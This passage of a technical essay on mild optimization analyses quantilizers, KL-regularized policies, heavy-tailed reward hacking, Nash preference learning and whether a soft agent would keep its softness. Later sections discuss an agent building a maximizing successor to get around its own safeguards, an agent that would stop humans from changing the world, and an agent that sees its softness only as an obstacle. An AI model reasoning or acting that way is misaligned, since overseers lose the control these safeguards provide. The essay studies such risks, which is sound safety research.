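Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using demonstrations by human players as the reference policy. In one, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right, so a maximizer stays on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot has to move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward, so a maximizer falls over. The third is a pinball game in which the designer wants a high score, but not one earned by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

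Quantilizers earned more true reward than maximizers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory offers a guarantee only for pinball, because the trick there can make the true reward lower than the score but never higher. The guarantee therefore didn't predict where quantilizing would beat imitation. One reason may be that the trained networks only approximated a quantilizer's probabilities.

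### Errors that a wider search will find

The KL-regularized policy can be extremely vulnerable to large reward errors on rare actions. Suppose we add a worthless action D to the three-action example, with a reference probability of one in a million. With β = 1, the policy takes D 0.4% of the time if its proxy reward is 10, 37% of the time if it is 15, and 99% of the time if it is 20. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes D with a probability of at most two in a million, whatever its proxy reward.

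Kwa and colleagues described a general version of this problem in 2024 and called it *catastrophic Goodhart*. It arises when the proxy reward is *heavy-tailed* under π0, meaning roughly that extreme scores are rare but not exponentially rare. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) restates the result that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π0. If the extra score is all error, the KL penalty does not prevent the agent from pursuing it.

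Later work has changed the penalty or narrowed the claim. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare actions. The best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by a power of the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold, much like the policies that lie between quantilizing and maximizing. The paper proves that this penalty prevents unlimited inflation of the score if the tails are not too heavy. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) keeps the KL penalty and proves performance guarantees for agents with somewhat wrong reward models, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

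Heavy tails also matter when a system generates many answers and keeps the best, because a large enough search has the same effect as an adversary even though nothing in the system is hostile. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a system that draws N responses, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring response left. If 1% of all responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the system returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time with N = 100 and 99% of the time with N = 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small.

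They also prove that staying close to the filtered reference distribution limits how far selection can amplify the filter's mistakes. They measure closeness by the *χ² divergence*, Σ p(a)²/π0(a) − 1, which is 0 when p equals π0. If 1% of the responses that pass the filter are unsafe and the divergence is at most 1, then at most 11% of the returned responses are unsafe, however large N is. Staying close does not correct the filter's mistakes, just as a soft policy could not correct the common-error proxy.

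Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a capable enough maximizer would cause a catastrophe without any adversary. In their model, most outcomes that an agent could bring about are bad, an agent that knows nothing is harmless, and knowing which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about which are good. They ask how much information about the designers' wishes a proxy must contain before a fully informed agent can safely maximize it. Their answer is at least

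KL(V† ‖ v) / α

bits. Here V† is the lowest acceptable value, v is roughly the value of maximizing an arbitrary objective, and α is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The KL term treats V† and v as the probabilities of two biased coins.

The strength of this result depends heavily on α. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and α of one in a million, the bound is only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. With α of one in a trillion, it is 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues argue that α is tiny for something like a coding agent, because any exact future is very unlikely to be attainable, but they do not measure it. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. An extension lets groups of similar outcomes share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement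 would remain very large.

They then show that limiting optimization can help, a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*. The agent follows a KL-regularized policy whose reference policy is uniform over the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies are sometimes better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing at most that much information and a positive β with which the agent does better than an uninformed one. This is unsurprising given the covariance rule, since even a crude proxy helps at a low β if it correlates positively with the true reward. But the theorem establishes only that some such proxy and β exist. It does not provide a way to find β, and a designer's own proxy might resemble the common-error proxy, for which no positive β helps.

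### An adversary limited by correlation

Gentle optimization helps only if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated under π0, so one might let the adversary choose any true reward with a given correlation ρ to the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) find the best policy against this adversary in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

Rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π0, and call the result z. Any true reward on the same scale can be written as ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · y, where y also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with z. The adversary controls only y. It does most harm by making y low wherever the policy has raised an action's probability in a way that z does not explain. The policy p therefore guarantees an improvement over π0 of

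ρ · E_p[z] − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ²(p ‖ π0) − E_p[z]² )

In the three-action example with ρ = 0.8, always taking A guarantees −0.16 standard deviations, always taking B guarantees 0.07, and the quantilizer with q = 0.5 guarantees 0.63. Randomizing helps because this adversary, too, has one limit shared across all actions.

Liu, Sun and Zheng trained agents with this objective in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and a language model trained on human feedback. They compared these agents with ones trained by ORPO, an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues that also penalizes χ² divergence but relies on a single proxy. The new agents had better worst-case results and were competitive on the actual true reward. In traffic and pandemic control, they also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. The new agents'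 results had a higher average and varied less than those of ORPO's agents over a wide range of correlations.

The worst-case results are weaker evidence than they look, because the new agents were trained to do well on that measure. The results on the true reward suggest that the errors in these environments were milder than the worst case. Designers also have no principled way to choose ρ. The researchers tried several values for each environment and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

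The limit, correlation under π0, also doesn't restrict the reward for actions π0 never takes, so the adversary can make those actions arbitrarily bad. A perfect agent would avoid them, but the trained agents relied on a second network to recognize them, and some still took them. The evaluation excludes those runs from the worst-case scores and reports their frequency separately. Training the second network for longer made ORPO's agents take such actions less often and improved their worst-case results, so part of the gain in robustness came from better estimation.

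### When answers compete

A model can face a strategic opponent even when no one bears it ill will, because majority preferences between answers can form a cycle. Suppose 40% of users rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, 35% rank them Y, Z, X, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. Then 65% prefer X to Y, 75% prefer Y to Z, and 60% prefer Z to X. Each user's ranking is consistent, but every answer loses to another by a majority, so a competitor who knows which answer a model always gives can offer one that most users prefer.

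No competitor can beat the right mixture. If the model gives X half the time, Y 20% of the time and Z 30% of the time, it wins on average half of its comparisons against any rival answer. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that social choice theorists call such a mixture a *maximal lottery*.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a training method. Instead of scoring each answer, they train a model to predict which of two answers a randomly chosen person would prefer, then look for the policy with the best guaranteed chance of winning against any other policy. They argue that this policy represents a divided population better than a single winner does, and that it changes smoothly as the population changes. A score-based method can switch entirely from one answer to another after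 a tiny shift in opinion.

In practice, the method also includes a KL penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the result as a game with a unique equilibrium, in which each player makes the best reply to the other after paying the penalty. The equilibrium policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(β · P(y beats π))

where P(y beats π) is the probability that a random person prefers answer y to an answer drawn from π. This is a KL-regularized policy whose proxy reward is an answer's chance of beating the policy itself. With cyclic preferences, the randomness has two sources, the penalty and the game. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, treat the penalty as a source of bias and show how to reach the equilibrium of the original game without it, provided that game has an equilibrium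 that uses every answer. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the penalty but has each policy compete against a population of opponents.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, every equilibrium of the unpenalized game is mixed exactly when no answer beats every other by a majority. In the paper's model of random rankings, the chance that such an answer exists shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows, so a mixture is almost always necessary when there are many answers. With three judges, the chance falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers. However, the model limits how much better one answer can be than another. Real judges agree that most strings of words are worthless, so the result may have little bearing on the few good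 answers that a trained model would consider.

It is also unclear what the opponent is. During training, it is another policy derived from the same model, but after deployment there may be no opponent. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that the method is inherently more pessimistic than training on a reward, and that this pessimism may not suit language models.

A real competitor may see the answer before replying, and then the mixture loses its advantage. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) studies a game in which a leader gives an answer and a follower sees it and tries to improve on it. In the example, the leader's best choice is X, which wins 40% of the time against Z. A mixture would win less often, because the follower could reply to each answer separately. Hiding the draw would raise the leader's best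 win rate by 10 percentage points.

Pásztor and colleagues also trained small language models by both methods. The leader and the Nash-trained model were almost exactly tied. When a trained follower saw either model's answer and wrote its own, an automated judge preferred the follower's answer about 60% of the time in both cases. Randomizing evidently did not protect the Nash-trained model from a rival that saw its answer, although the follower may have won by writing better answers rather than by exploiting a cycle.

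Randomness makes a model more vulnerable to some attackers. Wachi and colleagues cite work showing that repeated, randomly varied requests can greatly increase the chance of getting a harmful answer. A model that always refuses a request is safer than one that refuses it 99% of the time and samples a new response at each attempt, because an attacker who asks the second model 500 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

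### Does the randomness survive deployment?

Even if the errors are of the right kind, the guarantee holds only for the probabilities the theory prescribes. Some training runs leave little softness to begin with. Pásztor and colleagues tried three KL coefficients and selected the smallest, 0.001, which corresponds to β = 1,000 for a score between 0 and 1. At that β, a score advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 22,000, if training runs to completion.

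Developers can then change the policy again when they generate answers, often by setting a *temperature* T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Values below 1 favour likely outputs, and at T = 0 the model always gives the most likely one. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) used a temperature of 1.0 in training and 0.7 in evaluation. In the three-action example, a temperature of 0.7 changes the KL-regularized policy's probabilities from 0.37, 0.54 and 0.09 to 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. Its guarantee against the KL adversary barely falls, from 1.70 to 1.68. At T = 0, the agent always takes B and the guarantee drops to 1.08.

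Lowering the temperature differs from raising β because it favours whatever was already common. It made A less likely, even though A has the highest reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* similarly treats choosing the likeliest output and sampling at a changed temperature as solutions to different objectives from the task-reward objective. A language model applies the temperature to every word, so small losses can also add up. A loss of 0.017 per word, as in the example, would total about 8 over 500 words.

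Generating n answers from π0 and keeping the one with the highest score is fairly soft. This method selects any answer at most n times as often as π0 does, so the bound on harm is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. But if the answers come from a policy that is already soft, the two departures from π0 compound. Taking the best of four draws from the KL-regularized policy in the example raises A's probability from 0.37 to 0.84 and, against the quantilizer's adversary with k = 0.5, lowers the guarantee from 0.35 to −1.36.

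Sampling software can draw accurately from the probabilities a language model assigns to words. It is harder for an agent to choose a mixed strategy by reasoning and then carry it out, and current measurements suggest language models do this badly. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to produce random numbers from 15 standard distributions. When a model produced many numbers in one answer, the median pass rate on statistical tests was 7%. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

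The models can usually identify the correct probabilities even when they fail to follow them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes how a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will repeat that figure correctly but not match it when simulating tosses. Models trained on human preferences also avoid repeating themselves, as people do when they try to look random. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) cites game-playing agents that worked out the correct mixed strategy but could not follow it. An observant opponent can exploit such mistakes. In matching pennies, a player who means to play heads half the time but plays it 70% of the time can lose an average of 0.4 per round.

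Prompting can reduce the bias. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a model's simulated coin flips become fairer when it accepts or rejects proposed samples instead of producing one directly. *Mutual Debiasing* describes another method, in which the model first writes a random string and then derives its choice from it. A simpler remedy is to give the agent an ordinary random-number generator. *Mutual Debiasing* reports an earlier comparison in which Python's generators passed more than 87% of a standard set of randomness tests, while the best language model passed fewer than a third. The agent would still have to act on the number and keep it hidden.

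## Would a soft agent keep its own softness?

An agent with a good random-number generator can draw an action from the right distribution and still not want to carry it out. Zollman argues that this problem faces any theory that lets someone strictly prefer a mixture to one of the actions in it. If the draw selects that action, the person likes it less than the mixture they had before. They would rather not have learned the result, and they would rather draw again.

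In one of Zollman's examples, a traveller chooses between a short and a long layover. The short layover is better unless the first flight is late, and the traveller knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%. Suppose the short layover is worth 1 if the flight is on time and 0 if it is late, and the long layover is worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the same cases. The traveller judges each option by its expected value at the least favourable chance of delay. The short layover is then worth 0.3, the long one 0.36, and a fair coin toss between them 0.405, so the traveller asks a friend to toss a coin and book accordingly. If the friend announces that it is the short layover, the traveller has an option worth 0.3 and wishes they had booked the long one.

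Zollman describes this as a preference for ignorance. In classical decision theory, nobody should pay to avoid free information, but this traveller would pay the friend to keep quiet. A classical agent tosses a coin only between options it finds equally good, so it has nothing to regret afterwards.

Agents that like risk can have the same regret. In Lara Buchak's theory, an agent may adjust probabilities before using them to value a gamble. Zollman considers an agent that replaces each chance of doing better than a given outcome with its square root. One gamble loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise wins 2, and a second wins 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 2. The agent values the first at 1.38 and the second at 1.80, but a roughly even mixture at 2.42. If the agent randomizes and draws the first gamble, it wishes it had chosen the second.

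### When the adversary moves

Whether a KL-regularized agent has such regrets depends on when the adversary acts. The table shows each action's value to the agent after its draw, in the three-action example with β = 1.

| When the adversary acts | A | B | C | What the agent prefers after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning the policy, before the draw | 1.698 | 1.698 | 1.698 | No preference |
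| After seeing the drawn action | 0.697 | 1.084 | −0.693 | B |
| Never, because r is correct | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |

If the adversary has already chosen its changes to the rewards, all three actions are worth 1.698. The agent therefore expects 1.698 both before and after the draw, whichever action it draws, and would gain nothing by switching actions or drawing again. The same is true of the quantilizer with q = 0.5, whose adversary leaves A and B worth 1.2 each.

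This explains why the redraw pump can extract money from the agent. The agent would pay 1.001 to discard A, which is the difference between the 2.303 that an adversary would subtract from A if the agent always took it and the 1.302 that the adversary actually subtracted. The agent is paying for protection against a second move that the adversary does not get. Zollman similarly notes that the coin toss in Death in Damascus remains acceptable after the coin lands only if the oracle cannot read the traveller's mind again.

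If the adversary acts after seeing the draw, the regret is justified, because the KL-regularized policy has an expected value of 0.779 and always taking B would have been worth 1.084. Mixing has no benefit in this case and lowers the expected value by 0.305. If the agent instead trusts its proxy reward, it will switch to A whenever it draws B or C, which happens 63% of the time.

Even with the favourable timing, the agent is only indifferent, so it has no reason to obey the draw or to switch away from it. If it broke ties by choosing the highest proxy reward, it would always take A, and an adversary who knew this would subtract 2.303 from A in the first place. The agent therefore needs a rule that breaks ties in favour of the drawn action. It can endorse that rule in advance, because the adversary responds to the whole procedure, including what happens after the draw.

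An agent that judges everything by its worst case may not see it this way. Zollman's traveller knows that the weather will not respond to the booking, but works out the worst case again after the coin lands, and the worst-case chance of delay differs between the short and long layovers. A soft agent that re-evaluates like this has the same regret as the traveller, even if the errors in r never change.

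A fair comparison also has to use the same information for both options. When the absent-minded driver reaches a junction, the value of the plan rises from 9/8 to 9/7. Turning there is also worth 9/7, so the driver gains nothing by switching. Zollman thinks the driver is tempted to abandon the plan, but that compares the value of turning at the junction with the value of the plan at the start.

### Replanning under a KL penalty

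A single draw is the simplest case. An agent that works on a task for hours makes thousands of choices and may reconsider its plan before each one. The KL penalty suits such tasks well because divergence adds up over the steps of a plan, just as it does over the words of a language model's response.

This is because the probability of a sequence of events is a product, with one factor for each of the agent's choices and one for each response from the world. Dividing the sequence's probability under π by its probability under π0 cancels the world's factors, as long as the world responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it. This leaves a product of ratios, one for each choice, so its logarithm is a sum.

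The agent can therefore plan backwards from the end. Let V(s) be the best score it can achieve from situation s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a there and continuing in the best way. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V(s′) over the situations s′ that may follow

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ π0(a|s) · exp(β Q(s, a))

π(a|s) = π0(a|s) · exp(β · [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

The middle line is the *soft Bellman equation*. An ordinary maximizer would use the highest Q(s, a) as the value of a situation, but this equation uses a smoother average. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) derives these equations in a more general form, written for costs instead of rewards.

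Suppose the agent first chooses whether to stop, for a reward of 1, or to go on to the three-action choice. The reference policy does each half the time, and β = 1. Going on is worth 1.698, so the value of the first situation is

log(0.5 · e^1.698 + 0.5 · e^1) ≈ 1.409

and the agent goes on 67% of the time. If it instead made a complete plan at the start, it would assign probabilities of 0.332 to stopping, 0.245 to A, 0.361 to B and 0.061 to C. Once it has decided not to stop, the last three probabilities become 0.368, 0.541 and 0.092 when rescaled to add up to 1. These are the probabilities it would choose if it started planning at that point. Replanning has reproduced the original policy, and the agent has no reason to bind its later self.

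The adversary's limits have the same structure. In the sequential version of the game, Brekelmans and colleagues limit reward changes separately in each situation, so changing rewards less in one situation doesn't let the adversary change them more in another. Its best reply gives every action in a situation the same value, V(s). In the example, it subtracts 0.289 from going on and adds 0.409 to stopping, which makes both worth 1.409. At every step, the agent therefore has no reason to prefer another action to the one it drew. Brekelmans and colleagues use this equality, known as *path consistency*, to check whether a trained policy is optimal.

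Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence*, prove a similar result for systems that move continuously under random disturbances, such as robots. The divergence of a whole path becomes a penalty that adds up over time, at a rate proportional to the squared difference between the system's drift and the reference drift, measured relative to the noise. The agent can therefore plan from its current state without remembering how far it has already strayed. The result requires the controlled system and the reference to have the same noise, so this simple form can fail if the controls change the noise.

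Consistency also depends on how the agent treats luck. The soft Bellman equation takes a plain average over events the agent doesn't control. An agent could apply the exponential formula to those events too, as though it could shift the odds in its favor by accepting a penalty. With β = 1, it would value an even chance of 4 or 0 at 3.33 instead of 2. Bhole and colleagues give separate weights to departures from the reference policy and departures from the world's true probabilities, and show that a positive weight on the latter produces this risk-seeking. Such an agent can still plan backwards without contradicting itself, but its plans rely on good luck.

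Designers lose the benefit if they replace the penalty with a firm limit on total divergence. An agent with a limit of 1 that has used 0.9 has to remember that only 0.1 is left. If it gives itself a new allowance whenever it replans, the limit no longer restricts its total divergence.

A consistent policy can still be unsafe, for example if taking A even once would be a catastrophe. If the agent faces the three-action choice ten times, the KL-regularized policy has a total divergence of 4.86 and a 99% probability of taking A at least once, compared with 65% for the reference policy.

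### Replanning under a cap

Quantilizers have more trouble with sequences, because the caps on separate decisions multiply. With q = 0.5, ten decisions can make a particular sequence 1,024 times as likely as under π0. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but it gives the agent a reason to deviate from the plan halfway through.

Suppose an agent makes two decisions, each between a bold and a plain option that the reference policy chooses equally often. The bold option adds 2 to the proxy reward in the first decision and 1 in the second. There are four plans, each with a reference probability of 0.25, and the two that start with the bold option have the highest proxy reward. A quantilizer that samples from the top half of these plans therefore always chooses the bold option first. This uses its whole allowance for departing from the reference policy, so it has to follow that policy in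 the second decision and chooses the bold option half the time.

If the agent quantilizes again before the second decision, the bold option is the top half and the agent is certain to take it. The sequence of two bold choices then has a probability of 1, four times its reference probability, although the original plan allowed only a factor of two. An agent has to remember how much of its allowance it has used, because it cannot work this out from its present options alone.

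*Quantilal control*, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in a 2018 post listed under *Mild optimization*, removes the multiplication by assuming more about the errors. Kosoy assumes that hidden costs depend on the situations the agent is in and that these costs add up over time. The agent then maximizes

average reward − k · (the highest ratio of time spent in a situation under π to time spent there under π0)

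This has the same form as the quantilizer's guarantee, with shares of time in place of the probabilities of actions. Early steps can count for more than later ones when calculating these shares. If the reference policy spends 1% of the time in a dangerous situation, an agent whose highest ratio is 2 spends at most 2% of the time there, however many decisions it makes.

Kosoy proves that, when there are finitely many situations and actions, some best policy depends only on the current situation and the time. If later steps are discounted at a constant rate, the policy need not depend on the time either. It generally has to be random, but a computer can find it in polynomial time, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than maximizing.

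The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about costs. If two steps are harmless separately but disastrous together, the description of a situation has to record whether the agent has already taken one of them. Otherwise the adversary in the model cannot attach a cost to the combination, and the guarantee does not cover it. Recording enough history to cover every dangerous combination may make the number of situations vast again.

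Quantilal control can also give a different policy if the agent solves the problem again halfway through a task. An ordinary maximizer can compute one policy that is best from every starting point, but the worst hidden costs in quantilal control depend on where the agent starts. A situation that was rare under π0 at the beginning of the task may be common from where the agent is now, which changes how much cost the adversary can place there. The agent can keep its original policy, but it then needs a reason to defer to its earlier self.

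### The infrafunction update

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* supplies such a reason for agents that judge a plan by the worst case over a set of utility functions. The post proposes a way to update the set after the agent has observed some history h. Each utility function u in the set becomes

P(h) · u(h followed by the future) + what u earns in the branches where h does not happen

where P(h) is the probability of reaching h. The second term is an average over the other branches, weighted by their probabilities, and it uses what the agent would have done in each of them. It is a constant as far as the remaining decisions are concerned, but different utility functions have different constants. A function that does well in other branches gets a large one and is less likely to be the worst case.

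The quantilizer's draw shows why the constants matter. Suppose it has drawn A in the three-action example, with q = 0.5 and a budget for hidden costs of 0.5. In the other branch, which had a probability of 0.8, it drew B.

| After drawing A | Guarantee if the agent starts afresh | Guarantee after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | −2 | 1.2 |
| Switch to B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Switch to C | −1 | 0.6 |
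| Draw again | 1.2 | 0.84 |

An agent that starts afresh imagines the adversary spending its whole budget on A, so it would rather draw again. An agent that updates instead remembers that the adversary had one budget to cover both possible draws, so spending more on A would leave less for B. Keeping A is then its best choice, with the same guarantee of 1.2 that it had at the start.

By the post's dynamic-consistency theorem, this holds in general. In any environment, after any history, and however the agent behaves in the other branches, choosing its later behaviour by the updated goal makes the complete policy score at least as well, by the original goal, as switching to any other goal would. In particular, the agent never gains by turning its set of utility functions into a single one and maximizing that.

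The proof follows almost directly from the definition. When behaviour in the other branches is fixed, the updated score of a continuation equals the original score of the whole policy, so both scores rank continuations the same way. The more substantial claim is that an agent ought to evaluate its future in this way. The method depends on branches that did not occur, an "undesirable property" acknowledged in the post.

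To see why someone might refuse, suppose a fair coin decides whether a town gets a building site in the north or in the south. The council judges policies by their expected scores for jobs and housing and counts only the lower of the two. It has already agreed to build plan P if the site is in the north, which scores 4 for jobs and 1 for housing. If it would build plan Q in the south, which scores 1 for jobs and 4 for housing, both expected scores are 2.5. The coin comes up south, and the update requires the council to build Q.

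The town now has a score of 1 for jobs, and it will never get the site whose jobs were supposed to balance this. A council that started afresh would toss a second coin between P and Q, which has an expected score of 2.5 on both counts from that point. But before the first coin landed, a policy of building P in the north and tossing a coin in the south was worth only 1.75, because it neglected housing. The updated council does better by the original standard, but many residents would say it does worse by the standard that matters now.

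Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability supports the residents' position. Another objection is practical, since the agent has to know how it would behave in situations it never faced. For a language model, these could include every conversation it might have had. One commenter on the post worries more generally that an evaluation that needs randomness to be in place seems unstable and hard to combine with other parts of a design, but had no alternative to offer.

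The KL-regularized agent avoids most of this problem. Its adversary has a separate limit in each situation, so what the agent would have done in other situations doesn't affect its present choice. It only has to remember that its current action came from a draw, whereas the worst-case agent with a shared budget has to remember everything the adversary might have used the budget on instead. This is an advantage only if errors are limited separately in each situation, and a designer who thinks a flaw in r could be concentrated in one rare situation would not want to assume that they are.

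### Building a successor

An agent can preserve its own goal perfectly and still cause the behaviour its design was meant to prevent. It could write and run a program that maximizes r while remaining soft itself. Another commenter on the infrafunctions post therefore doubted that dynamic consistency was closely related to reflective stability. The commenter considered a design reflectively stable if the agent almost never follows a plan that gets around its own safeguards, for instance by building an optimizer that does not randomize.

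*Satisficers*, which accept any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, fail this test. *Mild optimization* describes a satisficer as reflectively consistent, because it can approve of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it can equally approve of building a maximizer. If the threshold in the three-action example is 2, the rule accepts both a helper that always takes A and one that always takes B, without favouring the milder one.

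A quantilizer that believes its own account of the errors has reason to prefer quantilizing to handing the choice to a program that always takes A. With a budget of 0.5, quantilizing guarantees 1.2, while delegating guarantees only −2, because the hidden costs of A are the same whoever takes it. Judged by these guarantees, the agent has a positive reason to keep its softness and to build it into any successor.

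The commenter agrees that an ordinary quantilizer is reflectively stable if the assumed limit on errors is true. If building some optimizer would lead to a disaster, the limit implies that the reference policy must rarely build it, and the quantilizer can build it only slightly more often. But the commenter argues that this hides most of the difficulty, which is finding a reference policy for which the limit is true. A simple distribution over possible programs or plans does not distinguish the ones that create optimizers from the rest. Optimizers tend to score highly, so they are overrepresented at the top of the ranking.

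Suppose the reference policy builds a maximizer 0.1% of the time, and doing so scores higher than anything else. Building a maximizer then makes up a tenth of the top 1% of the policy's actions and all of the top 0.1%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.001 builds one every time. If the maximizer does 5,000 units of harm, the average harm under the reference policy is 5. That is ten times the budget in the example, so the theorem about quantilizers no longer applies.

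Helpers can also make a rare action common. In the earlier example, a worthless action with a high proxy reward had a reference probability of one in a million, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 took it at most twice in a million. Suppose the agent can run a search program that finds this action and carries it out, and that people in the agent's position run search programs a tenth of the time. If running the program ranks first, the quantilizer runs it 20% of the time. With β = 1 and a proxy reward of 20 for the worthless action, the KL-regularized agent runs it almost every time. The risk may not appear in past records, because the programs people ran then were too weak to find the action.

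A second participant suggested using a record of human behaviour as the reference policy. People are not quantilizers, so they have no quantilizing step of their own to remove. But people build and run optimizing software, and if they build soft and hard optimizers equally often, a quantilizer has no reason to favour the soft ones. The first commenter added that the designers would need to know the reference policy was safe. To estimate its average harm by trial, they would have to run it many times, and some of those runs would include its most dangerous behaviour.

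The first commenter thinks infrafunctions can help in a way the post doesn't describe. Designers could draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and kinds of plan, then let the adversary do more damage outside them. If the agent worked out that a particular optimizer would lead across a boundary, it could reject that optimizer without relying on the reference policy to make it rare. The agent could also create helpers that use the same worst-case calculation and so randomize for the same reasons it does.

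If the proposal puts its boundaries around situations, the agent has a reason to prevent anyone, including people, from crossing them. An agent that treats an unfamiliar world as dangerous may try to stop humans from changing the world. Boundaries around the agent's own plans avoid this problem, but they are less useful for judging what a helper the agent builds will do.

It is also hard to define a successor. *Mild optimization* points out that even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target, and an agent may create many small optimizing devices without building a second agent. Optimization can also happen inside the agent's own reasoning, where picking the best candidate at an intermediate step may be as easy as picking a random good one. A cap on optimization in the final choice of action does not limit the search that produced the candidates. The entry calls for a measure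 of optimization that would count the work of such devices and internal steps as the agent's own, but offers none.

### When the agent learns that its reward is accurate

So far the size of the possible error has stayed the same. An agent that keeps its softness as protection against errors should want less of it as the errors become smaller. In the three-action example, if evidence reduces the budget for hidden costs from 0.5 to 0.05, an agent with the same standards should always take A, which guarantees 2.5 compared with the quantilizer's 2.1.

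For the KL-regularized agent, errors one tenth as large correspond to a β ten times as high. At β = 10, the agent takes A 99.98% of the time. A bound from Kim and Sreenath implies that the penalty lowers the agent's expected reward by at most 1/β times the maximizer's divergence from π0. This limit is 2.30 at β = 1 and 0.23 at β = 10. An agent with a high β would gain little by removing its penalty, but the penalty also does little to restrain it.

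*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* avoids this issue by assumption. It describes a quantilizer as an agent that believes its utility function is "unfixably corrupted" and has no other beliefs about the true one. The infrafunction update changes the constants attached to the utility functions but never uses evidence to rule a function out. The agent stays soft permanently because it never learns where the errors are. A designer who lets the agent learn more about what people want must either accept that its softness will shrink or find a reason for it to remain.

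There is a good reason for it to shrink slowly. The easiest way to test r is to draw actions from the reference policy and check whether they are as good as r indicates. Suppose the agent checks 1,000 of them and finds no hidden cost. It can conclude with 95% confidence that costly actions make up at most about 0.3% of the reference policy's probability. If no action can cost more than 50, the average hidden cost is at most 0.15. If a single action might cost 500,000, the average could be as high as 1,500.

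An action with a cost of 500,000 and a reference probability of one in a million would by itself use up a budget of 0.5, yet 1,000 draws would have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Checking ordinary behaviour therefore reveals little about the extreme actions a maximizer would find. An agent would be making a statistical mistake if it inferred from a long record of ordinary successes that it could safely maximize, and a careful soft agent should be able to recognize this. It would become less soft only as it gained evidence about rare actions, perhaps by testing high-scoring ones where they could do no damage.

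Good evidence about rewards can remove an agent's reason to randomize if that reason is only its own uncertainty, but not if it faces a real opponent. Ann can know the payoffs in matching pennies perfectly and still need to toss her coin, because the danger comes from Bob's knowledge of her policy. Her reason disappears only if Bob stops watching or loses interest in beating her. An agent that faces rivals or attackers may therefore have a lasting reason to randomize, with probabilities that suit those opponents.

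Designers who do not trust the agent to judge that evidence could fix β or q permanently. But if the agent came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that r was accurate, it would see its softness only as an obstacle and would consider a program that always took A an ideal helper.
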